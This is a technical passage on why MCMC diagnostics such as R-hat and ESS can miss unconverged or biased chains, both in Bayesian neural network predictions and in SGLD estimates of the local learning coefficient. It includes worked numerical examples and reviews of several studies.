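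Another weakness of the stopping rule is that it uses a cumulative average. Suppose that after 5,000 draws a chain enters a region where the probability of every correct answer is twice as high. After 100 more draws, the LPPD has risen by only 0.019, because the old draws still dominate. The longer a chain has run, the less a recent change affects the average, so the curve flattens partly because of the averaging itself. Computing the score separately for successive blocks of draws would show the change much sooner.

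If chains are allowed to disagree, we also have to decide how much weight each should have. Suppose that one region holds 90 percent of the posterior and gives a certain label a probability of 0.95, while the other holds 10 percent and gives it 0.15. The Bayesian prediction, which averages over the posterior, is 0.87. If half the chains start in each region and none crosses over, the average of the chains is 0.55, however long they run. Disagreement between chains is therefore a warning that their average may not be the posterior average, even if it predicts well on test data.

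Sommer and Rügamer, who argue strongly for sampling, accept much of this. They call the current reliance on classical diagnostics "often problematic", because diagnostics for weights are uninformative and those for functions can promote "misleading homogeneity". They also concede that nobody can guarantee convergence for a large network with a realistic amount of computation. They argue that sampling often gives better predictions and uncertainty estimates than the alternatives. Predictive performance is a reasonable standard for choosing a method, and held-out data can test it directly, but such a test provides little evidence about performance on inputs that differ from the held-out data.

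### Uncertainty about unfamiliar inputs

Predictive uncertainty matters most for safety when a system meets something unlike its training data. A medical triage system, for example, might refer a case to a doctor whenever its highest class probability is below 0.9. Suppose the posterior has two equally probable regions whose networks agree on all familiar cases. For an unusual case, networks in one region give "not urgent" a probability of 0.98, while networks in the other give it 0.30. The correct Bayesian prediction is 0.64, so the case should go to a doctor. If all the chains are in the first region, the system reports 0.98 and does not refer the case. R-hat is 1 for the unusual case as well as the familiar ones, because no chain has sampled the second region.

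If instead two of four chains are in each region, R-hat is still 1 for the familiar cases but very large for the unusual one. A researcher would find the problem only by monitoring an input of that kind. Unlike the LPPD, function-space R-hat doesn't require labels, so it can be computed on unlabelled images from a new hospital or on deliberately corrupted data.

In the reference experiment, Izmailov and colleagues repeated their comparison of one chain with the other two on CIFAR-10-C, which contains CIFAR-10 test images with 16 kinds of corruption at five intensities. Agreement on the most probable class fell from 94 percent on the clean images to 86 percent on the corrupted ones, and the average total variation distance between the predicted probabilities rose from 0.074 to 0.133. Some of this drop in agreement would occur even with perfect mixing, because the top classes more often have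 nearly equal probabilities when images are corrupted. But the Monte Carlo error in the predictions was nearly twice as large on the inputs where reliable uncertainty estimates were most needed, and diagnostics on the clean images could not have revealed this increase.

No set of monitored inputs can cover everything a deployed system might receive. The impossibility theorem for finite lists of checks applies to predictions as much as to weights, and predictions on two inputs may depend on different features of the network. It is sensible to monitor inputs near the decisions that matter, such as cases close to the referral threshold, and examples of the changes expected after deployment.

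Another approach is to test whether the uncertainty helps to detect unfamiliar images. Izmailov and colleagues used the highest class probability as the measure of confidence and compared random CIFAR-10 images with random images from other collections. The CIFAR-10 image received the higher confidence about 86 percent of the time against CIFAR-100, a similar collection with different classes, and 88 percent of the time against photographs of house numbers. Ensembles of 50 separately trained networks scored 85 percent on both comparisons, while a specialised detection method scored 88 percent on CIFAR-100 and 99 percent on house numbers.

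In the more recent language-model experiment that Sommer and Rügamer cite, sampling scored 95 percent on the same measure, compared with 80 percent for ordinary fine-tuning, although the sampled model had a slightly higher loss on English text. Results like these are evidence that the uncertainty helps to recognise those particular kinds of unfamiliar input, but not that the chains have converged, because a badly mixed chain or a method that uses no chain can also score well.

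### When a faithful sample predicts badly

Poor predictions on unfamiliar inputs do not prove that the chains failed, either. On clean CIFAR-10 images, Hamiltonian Monte Carlo was the most accurate of the main methods Izmailov and colleagues compared, at 89.6 percent. On corrupted images it fell to 70.9 percent, about the same as a single ordinary network, while an ensemble of 50 networks reached 77.0 percent and SGLD, a cruder sampler, reached 78.8 percent. Izmailov and colleagues suggest that good performance on corrupted data may be a sign that an approximate Bayesian method approximates the posterior poorly.

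The agreement figures support the view that incomplete mixing was not the only cause. One chain and the average of the other two chose the same class for 86 percent of the corrupted images, but the chosen class was correct for only about 71 percent. So the chains agreed on a wrong answer for at least 15 percent of the images.

Izmailov and colleagues trained a small network on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and added random noise to the test images. At one noise level, an ordinary trained network still classified almost 60 percent of the images correctly, but a single draw from the posterior classified only about 20 percent correctly. They argue that individual draws fit the training data less well than an optimized network does. Averaging many draws makes up for this on clean images but not on very noisy ones. The gap closed when they sampled from a much more concentrated version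 of the posterior. Concentrating the posterior changes the target distribution, so this result suggests that the original target caused the gap.

Izmailov and colleagues proposed a more specific mechanism in a follow-up, *Dangers of Bayesian model averaging under covariate shift* (2021), which Arnstad and colleagues describe and test. Some pixels near the edge of the MNIST images are black, with a value of zero, in every training example. The weights attached to these pixels never affect the training loss, so their posterior is the same as their prior. An optimizer with a Gaussian prior sets them to zero, but a correct sampler must keep drawing them at random. This is harmless as long as the pixels stay black. Suppose that test images have noise with a standard deviation of 0.5 in 100 such pixels, and that the prior variance of each weight is 0.2. The random weights then add a disturbance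 to the input of every hidden unit, with a standard deviation of

√(100 × 0.5² × 0.2) ≈ 2.2

More sampling cannot remove this disturbance, because it belongs to the posterior. Chains that sample these weights perfectly will agree, and R-hat for their predictions on the noisy images can be 1. A prior that puts substantial probability on weights of exactly zero should reduce the problem. Arnstad and colleagues found that under such a prior only 5 percent of the weights on always-black pixels were nonzero, compared with all of them under the Gaussian prior. The sparse network was clearly more robust to noise than the dense one, though less robust than an ordinary trained network. These results come from single runs that the researchers did not expect to converge, so part of the difference may come from the samplers. In a second network, whose filters scan the whole image, the two priors gave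 similar results.

To separate the two kinds of failure, a researcher can first run the chains longer or from new starting points, without changing the posterior. If predictions on the shifted inputs change, the chains have not sampled them adequately. If the predictions stay the same but labelled examples show that they are wrong, changing the prior, the model or the training data is more likely to help than a longer run. Predictions can also be stable because all the chains miss the same region, so the second diagnosis is more reliable when the starting points are more varied.

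## What does an unconverged chain do to the local learning coefficient?

An incompletely mixed chain can make a predicted probability too high or too low, but a chain that is too short normally makes the local learning coefficient (LLC) too low. Several such chains tend to give similar low values, so R-hat does not detect the error.

### An exponent for volume

Take trained weights w* at a local minimum of the loss L. Let V(r) be the volume of nearby weight settings whose loss is less than r above L(w*). For small r this volume follows a power law:

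V(r) ≈ c × r^λ

The exponent λ is the LLC. (Some networks have an extra factor, a power of −log r, which does not affect λ.)

With a single weight and the loss w², the allowed weights lie between −√r and √r. This interval has length 2√r, so λ = 1/2. With the loss w⁴, the length is 2r^(1/4), so λ = 1/4. Halving r shortens the first interval by 29 percent and the second by 16 percent. Lau and colleagues also interpret λ as the number of extra bits needed to specify the low-loss region after halving r.

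When directions in weight space affect the loss independently, their exponents add. A network with 200 quadratic directions has an LLC of 100, and a direction that does not affect the loss adds nothing. Steepness does not change the exponent. If the loss is 0.01w² instead of w², the interval is ten times as long for every r, but the exponent is still 1/2. But a sampler needs about a hundred times as many steps to explore the shallower direction.

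### From volume to average loss

Nobody can measure V(r) directly in a space with millions of dimensions. Lau and colleagues estimate λ from the average loss under the localized posterior:

λ̂ = nβ × (E[L(w)] − L(w*))

If we ignore the localizing penalty and the volume grows as r^λ, the rescaled excess loss u = nβ(L(w) − L(w*)) has density proportional to u^(λ−1) e^(−u). This is a gamma distribution with mean and variance both equal to λ, so averaging u recovers the exponent. Even with perfect sampling, a trace of u fluctuates with a standard deviation of √λ.

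The choice β = 1/log n comes from the free energy of a region, which is minus the logarithm of its unnormalized posterior probability. For a region around w* the free energy is approximately

n L(w*) + λ log n

and at β = 1/log n the average of nL(w) equals this to leading order. The region with the lowest free energy has the most posterior probability, so Bayesian learning trades accuracy against λ. Suppose one solution has a loss higher by 0.001 and an LLC lower by 50. The posterior favours it until n reaches about 670,000, and then favours the more accurate solution.

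The program runs SGLD from w* and records the loss on each batch. After the burn-in, it averages the recorded losses, subtracts the loss at w* on the whole dataset and multiplies by nβ. Using batch losses saves computation but makes the trace noisy. If a million examples have losses with a standard deviation of 0.1 and each batch holds 500, the choice of batch alone gives each recorded value a standard deviation of about 320 on the LLC scale. Lau and colleagues shuffle the data once and split it into batches, so most of this noise cancels over a complete pass.

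### Following the coefficient through training

The trade-off between loss and λ suggests that a network might learn in stages, moving from simple, inaccurate solutions to more complex, accurate ones. *Loss Landscape Degeneracy and Stagewise Development in Transformers* (Hoogland, Wang and colleagues, 2025) looked for such stages in two small transformers. One was a language model with two layers and about 3 million weights. The other had about 50,000 weights and learned to solve regression problems from examples in its input.

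They estimated the LLC at many checkpoints, which are copies of the weights saved during training. They then smoothed the resulting curve, took its derivative with respect to the logarithm of training time, and placed a boundary wherever the curve was almost level. This gave five stages for each network. In the language model, most of the stages coincided with changes that they could identify by other means:

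| Training steps | Change in LLC | Change in test loss | What the language model learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–900 | +26.4 | −2.33 | Which token (word or word fragment) tends to follow which |
| 900–6,500 | +22.5 | −1.22 | Common longer sequences, and the use of position |
| 6,500–8,500 | −1.57 | −0.18 | Attention heads that look at the previous token |
| 8,500–17,000 | +8.62 | −0.40 | Induction heads, which continue a pattern seen earlier in the text |
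| 17,000–50,000 | +1.77 | −0.34 | No significant change found |

The regression model had larger swings, including a rise of 149 and a later fall of 44.1. Training runs with other random seeds gave similar divisions.

A checkpoint in the middle of training is usually not at a local minimum, so the chain may find weights with a lower loss than w*, which can make the estimate negative. With a million examples and β = 1/log n, a fall of 0.001 in the average loss lowers the estimate by 72. Lau and colleagues suggest smaller steps, shorter chains or a stronger localizing penalty, but warn that the chain may explore too little with either of the first two. If a researcher shortens the chain until the estimate turns positive, the estimate may still be wrong, without a negative sign to show it. Hoogland and colleagues report stable estimates throughout training when the penalty is strong enough,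 although an estimate can be stable without having converged.

### A hundred slow directions

Suppose a network has 200 directions in which the loss is quadratic, so its LLC is 100. In 100 of them the loss is steep and the chain settles in 10 steps, meaning that the gap between the average excess loss and its final value shrinks to 1/e (37 percent) of its initial size. In the other 100 the loss is 10,000 times shallower and settling takes 100,000 steps. The localizing penalty is negligible, and so is step-size bias, which would add only about 1 to the estimate.

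A chain that starts at w* has no excess loss in any direction. After t steps, a direction with settling time s contributes on average

½ × (1 − e^(−t/s))

to the estimate. At step 1,000 the steep directions contribute their full 50. Each shallow direction contributes about 0.005, or 0.5 for all of them together. The average is therefore 50.5, about half the correct value, and it rises very slowly:

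| Step | Average of nβ(L(w) − L(w*)) |
|---|---|
| 100 | 50.0 |
| 1,000 | 50.5 |
| 10,000 | 54.8 |
| 100,000 | 81.6 |
| 300,000 | 97.5 |

A trace plot would not show the rise in the first 1,000 steps. The steep directions alone make the trace fluctuate with a standard deviation of √50, or about 7, while it drifts by less than 0.5 between steps 100 and 1,000. Batch noise would further hide the drift.

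The numerical diagnostics also fail to detect the problem. Suppose we run four chains for 5,000 steps each and discard the first 100. The loss decorrelates quickly because nearly all its variation comes from the steep directions. The total ESS is about 1,000 and R-hat is about 1.002, which comfortably meet the usual thresholds. The estimate is about 51, with a standard error of 0.2. Geweke's statistic for a single chain is typically around 1.1 in absolute value, below the usual limit of 2. Pooling many chains would eventually make the drift statistically significant, but we couldn't tell from a measured drift of 2 that the estimate is 49 too low.

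R-hat is close to 1 here, even though the estimate is half the true value, because every chain starts at w*. If the chains started from independent draws from the target, their shallow directions would have different amounts of excess loss, and these differences would last for the whole run. R-hat would then be about 1.4, even though the average over many such chains would be correct. Researchers cannot simply start chains this way, because they do not have draws from the target, and carelessly chosen starting points might belong to other solutions.

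Monitoring R-hat for the weights would not distinguish the shallow directions from completely flat ones, which contribute nothing to the LLC, because R-hat would be near 1.7 for both.

A real network's settling times may be spread evenly on a logarithmic scale, with, say, 50 directions for every factor of ten, rather than falling into two distinct groups. Each tenfold increase in run length then adds 25 to the estimate. The trace climbs visibly at first but rises by only about 1.1 between steps 9,000 and 10,000, so on an ordinary plot it appears to have levelled off, even though running ten times as long would add another 25.

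A chain is especially likely to converge slowly along degenerate directions. With the loss w⁴, it has to spread much further from w* than with the loss w² before the loss confines it, which takes roughly √(nβ) times as long. That factor is about 270 for a million examples at β = 1/log n. If the chain has not settled along a quartic direction, that direction contributes less than its true 1/4 to the estimate, so the network looks more degenerate than it is.

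### What a short chain measures instead

Write h for the curvature of the loss in one direction. The settling time is then s = 1/(ε nβ h), where ε is the step size. If the run is much shorter than every settling time, the sum of the contributions simplifies to

(ε nβ t / 2) × (sum of the curvatures)

The sum of the curvatures is the trace of the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss. The trace is a standard measure of how sharp a minimum is and, unlike the LLC, depends on steepness. A very short chain therefore measures sharpness multiplied by the run length. In a longer run, the steep directions each contribute the correct 1/2, but the shallow ones still contribute in proportion to their curvature, so the estimate mixes the LLC with sharpness.

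Such a mixture can produce a stage in the estimates that does not exist in the LLC. Suppose the 100 shallow directions become ten times steeper during training, so that they settle in 10,000 steps instead of 100,000. The LLC is still 100, but an estimate taken at step 1,000 rises from 50.5 to 54.8. This increase is larger than the changes in two of the five language-model stages. The stage with a change of −1.57 is particularly vulnerable. The model has about 3 million weights, and the estimate would fall by 1.5 if only three steep directions became too shallow to settle.

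An unconverged chain can also cause the estimate to miss a real stage. If 20 of the shallow directions become completely flat, the LLC falls from 100 to 90, but the estimate at step 1,000 falls only from 50.5 to 50.4.

There is evidence that the stages in the small transformers are not just artefacts of this kind. Hoogland and colleagues found that the model's attention heads and predictions changed at matching times. For the regression model, they also found that the LLC estimates showed clear boundaries where Hessian statistics did not. The two would not differ in this way if the LLC estimates measured only the trace of the Hessian. But they could differ if the estimates reflected a mixture of the trace and λ, so the comparison does not establish the size of any change in λ. A change in curvature would also be a real event in training, even though it is not a change in λ.

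An unconverged chain can also rank two networks in the wrong order. Suppose network A has the 100 steep and 100 shallow directions described above, and network B has 120 steep directions and no others. Their LLCs are 100 and 60, but the estimates at step 1,000 are 50.5 and 60, so B looks more complex than A. If the two solutions are equally accurate, these estimates would give the wrong prediction of which one the posterior prefers. Even when the order is right, an error in the size of the difference can change the prediction. In the earlier example, if the estimates missed half of the LLC difference of 50 because of slow directions, the predicted switch between solutions would move from about 670,000 training examples to about 317,000.

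Lau and colleagues trained an image classifier with different settings and found that higher learning rates, smaller batches and more momentum went with lower LLC estimates and better test accuracy. Lower exponents would explain the lower estimates, but so would equal exponents with shallower curvature if the chains had not settled. They note that the true LLC of this network is unknown and recommend comparing estimates between similar models rather than relying on their absolute values. That is reasonable if the chains have settled to the same degree in each model, but using the same step size and run length does not ensure this.

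### How researchers check their chains

Lau and colleagues recommend running the chain until the loss stops rising and discarding everything before that point. They stress that the trace must be truly flat, because even a slow upward slope can mean the coefficient is significantly underestimated. They also recommend monitoring the acceptance probability that MALA would have assigned to the sampler's steps, ideally keeping it between 0.9 and 0.95. This detects steps that are too large but not slow settling, which gets worse when the step size is reduced to raise the acceptance probability. Their recommendations, which come mostly from experience with deep linear networks, do not include R-hat or ESS.

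*Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers* (Carroll, Hoogland and colleagues, 2025) describes its checks in unusual detail. The team trained transformers with 2.65 million weights on regression problems drawn from a fixed set of M tasks. For intermediate values of M, the network first approached ridge regression, a general method that also works on new tasks, and later specialized in the M tasks it had seen. Carroll and colleagues explain this by the trade-off between loss and complexity. Their explanation requires the specialized solution's LLC to grow with M and overtake the general solution's, and the estimated LLCs did both.

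Each estimate used eight chains started from w*, with the first 2,500 steps discarded and the next 1,500 recorded. The step size was chosen from a range in which it hardly affected the estimate. In the example with 100 slow directions, doubling the step size would change the estimate at step 1,000 only from 50.5 to about 51 (again ignoring step-size bias), so the estimate can be this insensitive to step size even when half of the LLC is missing.

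Geweke's test indicated that most of Carroll and colleagues' chains were far from convergence, but they disregarded these results because the trends looked too small to matter. They used the relative percentage difference instead, which is the mean of the last half of the record minus the mean of the first tenth, divided by the overall mean. It was below 1 percent for 16 of 25 checkpoints and below 2 percent for 22. They are right that a statistically significant trend can be unimportant in practice, but in the slow-direction example, the expected percentage difference between steps 100 and 1,000 is about 0.6 percent, measured on the LLC scale, while the estimate is about 50 percent too low. A small trend over the recorded steps limits the remaining error only if we know how long the trend will continue.

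They also used R-hat, citing 1.1 or 1.2 as the customary limits, but their discussion gives no R-hat values. They do not report an ESS either; the "effective sample size" in their list of settings is another name for nβ.

At their settings of ε = 0.00005 and nβ = 30, a quadratic direction of curvature h settles in about 667/h steps. A direction of curvature 1 was therefore nearly settled when recording began, but one of curvature 0.01 would have reached only about 6 percent of its final contribution by the end of the run. How much this matters depends on how many low-curvature directions the network has, which the loss trace does not show.

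Running these chains to full convergence would make them match their stated target better, but they might no longer describe the trained network. The localizing penalty was so weak (γ = 0.01) that in a flat direction it would let the samples spread to a standard deviation of 10. In 4,000 steps they spread to only about 0.45, so the chains stayed near w* mainly because the runs were short.

Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that individual checkpoints may be "underconverged", and say that the traces appear stable except at the final checkpoints of runs with few tasks (small M). If the loss was still rising in those traces, the LLC estimates for small M are too low. Correcting them would make the estimated LLC grow less steeply with M and could move the point at which the specialized solution overtakes the general one. The explanation might still hold, but the estimates that need the most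 correction are on one side of the comparison.

Cullen, Estan-Ruiz and colleagues (2026) used much shorter chains in *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory*. In grokking, a network fits its training data early but performs well on new data only after much more training. In their small networks trained on modular addition, the LLC estimate rose to a peak and then fell as the networks began to generalize. They averaged the main result over 100 random seeds, which shows that the pattern is repeatable but not that the chains converged, because every seed can have the same bias.

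They ran three chains with 100 burn-in steps and 600 draws each. A quadratic direction would be 95 percent settled by the end of burn-in only if its curvature was about 10 or more, given their step size of 0.0001, nβ = 30 and γ = 5, and assuming one step per draw. Their description of the sampler settings includes no R-hat, ESS or trace plot. They kept the settings fixed across all runs and caution that the absolute values depend on the estimator, so they interpret only trends and comparisons.

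One of those comparisons tests a formula they derived for the trained networks, in which the LLC grows linearly with the number of hidden units. The estimates also grew linearly, which supports the predicted trend but is weak evidence of convergence, because chains that had converged in only the same fraction of directions at every width would also give a straight line. Lau and colleagues, by contrast, tuned the step size and run length separately for each model size, because larger models needed smaller steps and therefore more of them.

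Cullen and colleagues also plotted the trace of the Hessian. It followed the LLC estimate closely until the end of grokking, as expected if short chains mostly measure curvature. After that, the estimate kept falling while the trace rose, so the estimate is not just a rescaled trace. Cullen and colleagues attribute this divergence to the network becoming simpler overall while its remaining active directions become sharper. Chains that have settled along only some directions could produce the same pattern, because steepening a direction along which the chain has already settled raises the trace without raising the estimate.

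*Measuring Dead Directions* (Shirodkar, 2026) used R-hat to decide which LLC estimates to keep. Part of the study tests a method, introduced in earlier work by Shirodkar and Narayanan, that takes less compute than sampling. It counts the hidden units that no longer contribute to the output and lowers the LLC estimate based on that count. Shirodkar compared it with SGLD on 18 checkpoints of networks trained on modular addition, keeping only those with an R-hat of at most 1.1 and a positive SGLD estimate. This left 11 checkpoints from seven models. Some of the excluded checkpoints had negative estimates, which must be wrong because a true LLC is never negative.

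The two methods' rankings of the 11 remaining checkpoints had a rank correlation of 0.66. Both methods gave higher values to every model from one family of optimizers than to every model from the other, but within a single training run their estimates moved in opposite directions. Excluding chains that disagree or give impossible values is sensible, but an R-hat cutoff of 1.1 is loose, and chains that all start at w* can pass a much stricter cutoff while they are still settling. The R-hat values therefore cannot show which method was wrong about the changes within a run.

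## Can a chain that mixes well still give the wrong answer?

A chain can also converge to the wrong distribution without the usual diagnostics detecting it. Suppose a sampler mistakenly uses half the intended value of β, and four chains pass every check. The estimate of the local learning coefficient (LLC), which multiplies the average excess loss by the intended nβ, will be twice what it should be. R-hat, ESS and Geweke's statistic don't reveal the error because they compare a chain only with its own earlier draws or with other chains that ran the same code.

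### Steps that are too large

Careful programming can prevent a wrong β, but it cannot remove SGLD's step-size bias. We can derive this bias exactly for one direction w in which the target is a Gaussian centred on 0. Let a be the curvature of minus the log density, so that the correct variance is 1/a. One Langevin step of size ε gives

w′ = (1 − εa/2) w + √ε × noise

If w has variance v, then w′ has variance (1 − εa/2)²v + ε. In the long run the two variances are equal, so

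v = ε / (1 − (1 − εa/2)²) = 1 / (a(1 − εa/4))

This is larger than 1/a for every step size below 4/a, the point at which the chain diverges. If we ignore the localizing penalty, the direction contributes av/2 to the LLC estimate, when it should contribute 1/2. At εa = 1 it contributes 2/3, which is a third too much.

The chain nevertheless mixes very well at this step size. With four chains of 1,000 draws, R-hat for the loss is about 1.001, and it tends to 1 as the run gets longer. Up to εa = 2, larger steps improve the diagnostics and make the estimate worse:

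| εa | ESS of the loss per 1,000 draws | Contribution to the LLC (correct value 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 51 | 0.51 |
| 0.5 | 280 | 0.57 |
| 1 | 600 | 0.67 |
| 2 | 1,000 | 1.00 |

At εa = 2, successive draws are independent, so a researcher who chose the step size with the highest ESS would get an estimate twice the correct value. Cai (2026), in *Noise-Debiased Thermodynamic Variance for Local Learning Coefficient Probes*, checked the formula by simulation on the loss w². For εa = 0.2 and 0.4, the formula predicts contributions of 0.526 and 0.556, and the simulations gave 0.528 and 0.555.

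Estimating the gradient from a small batch makes the variance larger still. If the batch gradient of the log density has variance s² in this direction, each step adds a further ε²s²/4 to the variance, and v grows by a factor of 1 + εs²/4. When a network's predicted probabilities match the true distribution of the data, the variance of the gradient on a single example equals the curvature of the loss. Then s² = a × nβ/m for batches of m examples. With a million examples, β = 1/log n and batches of 500, nβ/m is about 145. At εa = 0.01 the finite step makes the variance only 0.25 percent too large, but the batch noise adds 36 percent. (The noise is much weaker in a network that fits every training example almost perfectly, because the individual gradients are then close to zero.)

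Smaller steps reduce both biases, but the chain then needs longer to explore the shallow directions. In *Estimating the Local Learning Coefficient at Scale*, Furman and Lau (2024) warn that small steps give estimates that are too low and large steps give estimates that are too high. These two errors can cancel. Suppose the steps are 18 times as large in the network with 100 steep and 100 shallow directions, whose LLC is 100. At step 1,000, the steep directions contribute 91 instead of the correct 50, and the shallow ones contribute 8 instead of 50. The total is 99, which is nearly correct even though both parts are badly wrong.

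The MALA acceptance probability is a better check on step size because it uses the target density, but a chain can pass it and still overestimate the LLC. With exact gradients and 100 equally steep directions, at an acceptance probability of 0.9, the bottom of the recommended range, each direction contributes about 6 percent too much, which adds about 3 to an LLC of 50. Furman and Lau's written instructions for correcting low acceptance are also backwards, since the step size needs to be smaller, not larger.

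### A benchmark with known answers

A more direct test is to run the sampler on a network whose LLC is already known. Deep linear networks are suitable because they have exact LLC formulas. For example, if a network with two layers of 100 × 100 weights represents a linear map of rank 50, the LLC is 4,687.5 at the most degenerate weights that represent that map. It would be 10,000 if the data constrained all 20,000 weights.

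Furman and Lau compared SGLD estimates with theory on randomly generated deep linear networks of up to 100 million parameters and found close agreement. But their formula gives the lowest LLC of any solution, and the randomly chosen solution they tested could have had a higher one. They also compared SGLD with MALA on a small ReLU network, and the estimates agreed almost exactly. Since MALA corrects for finite steps, this suggests that the bias was small at the step size they used. It is weak evidence that SGLD explored slow directions well, because both samplers used the same step size and would have explored those directions about equally slowly.

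Hitchcock and Hoogland instead constructed solutions whose exact LLC they could calculate. They began with matrices of zeros and ones, then inserted random invertible matrices and their inverses between the layers, which makes the weights look more realistic without changing the LLC. They tested both "special" solutions, which are the most degenerate, and "generic" ones, which are usually less so. Calculating the LLC of a generic solution means solving a series of integer optimization problems, which limited those tests to about 10,000 parameters. They tested special solutions at four sizes, from about 100,000 to 100 million parameters.

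They tested five samplers on 100 problems, with one chain per estimate. The table gives the results for the small networks:

| Sampler | Difference from SGLD | Generic solutions | Special solutions |
|---|---|---|---|
| SGLD | – | Accurate | Too low |
| RMSPropSGLD | Takes smaller steps for weights with large recent gradients | Too high | Roughly right, sometimes slightly high |
| AdamSGLD | Also averages recent gradients | Too high | Roughly right, sometimes slightly high |
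| SGHMC | Adds momentum and friction | Accurate | Accurate on average |
| SGNHT | Adds momentum and adjusts the friction automatically | Accurate | Accurate on average |

Every sampler's estimates varied more at special solutions than at generic ones. Increasing SGLD's step size did not correct its underestimation and caused more numerical failures. Hitchcock and Hoogland have no explanation for why the two adaptive samplers overestimated.

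On the larger networks, which were tested only at special solutions, the adaptive samplers RMSPropSGLD and AdamSGLD did best. Each sampler had an average relative error near zero at some step size, but these two were accurate over a wider range of step sizes and their estimates varied less. At the step sizes where SGLD's average error was close to zero, many of its runs diverged and returned no estimate, so the average includes only the runs that didn't diverge. The adaptive samplers' advantage was clearest at 1 million and 10 million parameters, smaller at 100 million and uncertain at 100,000.

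Hitchcock and Hoogland also measured how often a sampler ranked two networks correctly by LLC. The adaptive samplers again did well over a wider range of step sizes, including some too small to give accurate LLC values. This ranking task was fairly easy, though, because many pairs of networks had LLCs that differed severalfold. Widths in the 10-million class ranged from 500 to 2,000, and at special solutions the LLC is between about a quarter and a half of the square of the network's width. Ranking two checkpoints of one network whose LLCs differ by 3 percent is much harder.

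A bad step size is also easier to notice with RMSPropSGLD than with AdamSGLD. Above a certain step size, RMSPropSGLD's loss trace shows large spikes and its estimates exceed the theoretical maximum, half the number of parameters, by orders of magnitude. AdamSGLD deteriorates gradually, and its traces give no obvious warning. To test step-size sensitivity in language models, Hitchcock and Hoogland estimated the LLC of individual attention heads in a four-layer transformer at different points in training. RMSPropSGLD gave similar curves for a range of step sizes and returned no number when the steps were too large. SGLD's curves were less consistent, and it could return plausible but wrong values without warning. The true LLC of these heads is unknown, so the experiment can show that RMSPropSGLD is more consistent but not whether it is accurate. Its estimates for the generic linear networks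 were consistently too high.

In the comparison of generic and special solutions, Hitchcock and Hoogland used the step size that gave each sampler the best average accuracy. This is a more serious limitation for someone studying an ordinary network, where the LLC is unknown and the step size can't be chosen this way. They also ran one chain per estimate, so the benchmark does not show whether R-hat would have flagged any of the errors.

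Deep linear networks also lack some kinds of degeneracy. Their LLC is always half the local codimension, which is roughly the number of independent directions that lead away from the set of solutions. In other models the LLC can be lower than half the codimension, as it is for the loss w⁴. Good results on linear networks therefore don't guarantee good results on networks with this kind of degeneracy.

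### How strongly the samples are held in place

Even a perfect sampler gives different LLC estimates for different strengths γ of the localizing penalty. If the loss is quadratic with curvatures h₁, h₂ and so on, the estimate is

λ̂ = ½ × Σ nβhᵢ / (nβhᵢ + γ)

A direction adds nearly 1/2 to the LLC estimate if its curvature is well above γ/(nβ), and almost nothing if its curvature is well below that. If a network has 50 directions for every factor of ten in curvature, each tenfold increase in γ lowers the estimate by about 25, even though the network's LLC has not changed.

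In their study of grokking on modular addition, Cullen and colleagues estimated the LLC of one trained network with many combinations of γ and step size. The estimates differed by orders of magnitude and had a log-linear relationship with γ. Because the step size also varied, these differences may reflect sampler error as well as changes in the target. γ/(nβ) is 0.17 at the settings for their main results and 0.0003 at the settings Carroll and colleagues used for transformers that learned linear regression. A direction with curvature 0.01 would contribute 0.03 to the LLC estimate at the first settings and 0.48 at the second, so LLC values from the two studies are not on the same scale even if every chain converged.

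There may be no satisfactory value of γ. Ji, Wang and Sun (2026) studied the billion-parameter language model Pythia-1B in *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale*. With a penalty of the usual strength, sampling moved each weight by several times its own size and produced networks whose predictions differed from the trained model's. A penalty strong enough to preserve the predictions left the loss with almost no influence on the samples. In the formula above, every nβh is then far below γ, so the estimate measures sharpness instead of the LLC, as it does for a very short chain.

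Ji and colleagues avoided this choice by changing one component of the model at a time and restricting the samples to a region where the predictions stay nearly the same. They also evaluated a quadratic approximation of the loss on the same samples to isolate the effect of curvature. They concluded that what a sampler finds beyond curvature comes from leaving this region.

### Negative estimates

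When a checkpoint is not at a minimum, the slope of the loss alone can make the estimate negative. Suppose the loss near the checkpoint is exactly linear, with gradient g, so it has no curvature at all. The localized posterior is then a Gaussian whose centre lies a distance nβ‖g‖/γ downhill from the checkpoint. The average loss is lower than the checkpoint's by nβ‖g‖²/γ, and multiplying by nβ gives Cai's formula for the estimate:

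λ̂ = −(nβ)²‖g‖² / γ

With a million examples, β = 1/log n and γ = 100, a gradient of length 0.001 is enough to make the estimate −52. Chains that sample this distribution perfectly will agree on −52. If the network also has curved directions that contribute 100, the estimate is 48, which looks reasonable but is about half the curved directions' correct contribution.

Cai trained five small networks on the MNIST handwritten digits and estimated the LLC at checkpoints across 100 epochs (passes through the training data). After the first epoch, the average estimate was −3,161. It stayed negative until epoch 8, then reached 253 at epoch 40 and 373 at epoch 100.

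Subtracting a different reference loss makes the estimate positive but does not fix the underlying problem. At epoch 1, the estimate is 235 if the reference is the lowest loss found along the chain, and 4,322 if it is a low loss from the end of training. Both estimates come from the same samples as the negative one. Ji and colleagues instead measured how far the predictions move from the checkpoint's own predictions. The checkpoint is then an exact minimum with a value of zero, so the estimate cannot be negative. But this measures how tightly the network's current predictions constrain the weights, rather than how tightly its fit to the data constrains them.

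### Noise in the recorded loss

One can also avoid choosing a reference loss by using the variance of the loss. The rescaled excess loss has a mean and a variance that both equal the LLC under the ideal conditions described earlier, so

λ̂ = (nβ)² × Var(L)

also estimates the LLC. Adding a constant to every loss does not change its variance. Cai took this approach from earlier work by Toru Imai and adapted it to losses measured on small batches, where part of the variance comes from the choice of batch. Multiplying by (nβ)² magnifies that part too.

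The correction is to measure the loss on N separate batches at every sampled setting of the weights. These batches must be independent of the ones used to move the chain. The program averages the N losses at each setting and computes the variance of these averages along the chain, which Cai calls the raw variance once it has been multiplied by (nβ)². The spread among the N losses at a single setting can only come from batch noise, so the program uses it to estimate the noise and subtracts it:

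corrected estimate = (nβ)² × [variance of the averages − mean of (s²/N)]

where s² is the variance among the N losses at one setting. Cai proves that, whatever path the chain took, this is an unbiased estimate of the variance that the full-data loss would have had along that path. On the loss w² with artificial noise, the raw variance gave 6.83 and the corrected estimate was 0.58. The value expected for that step size was 0.55.

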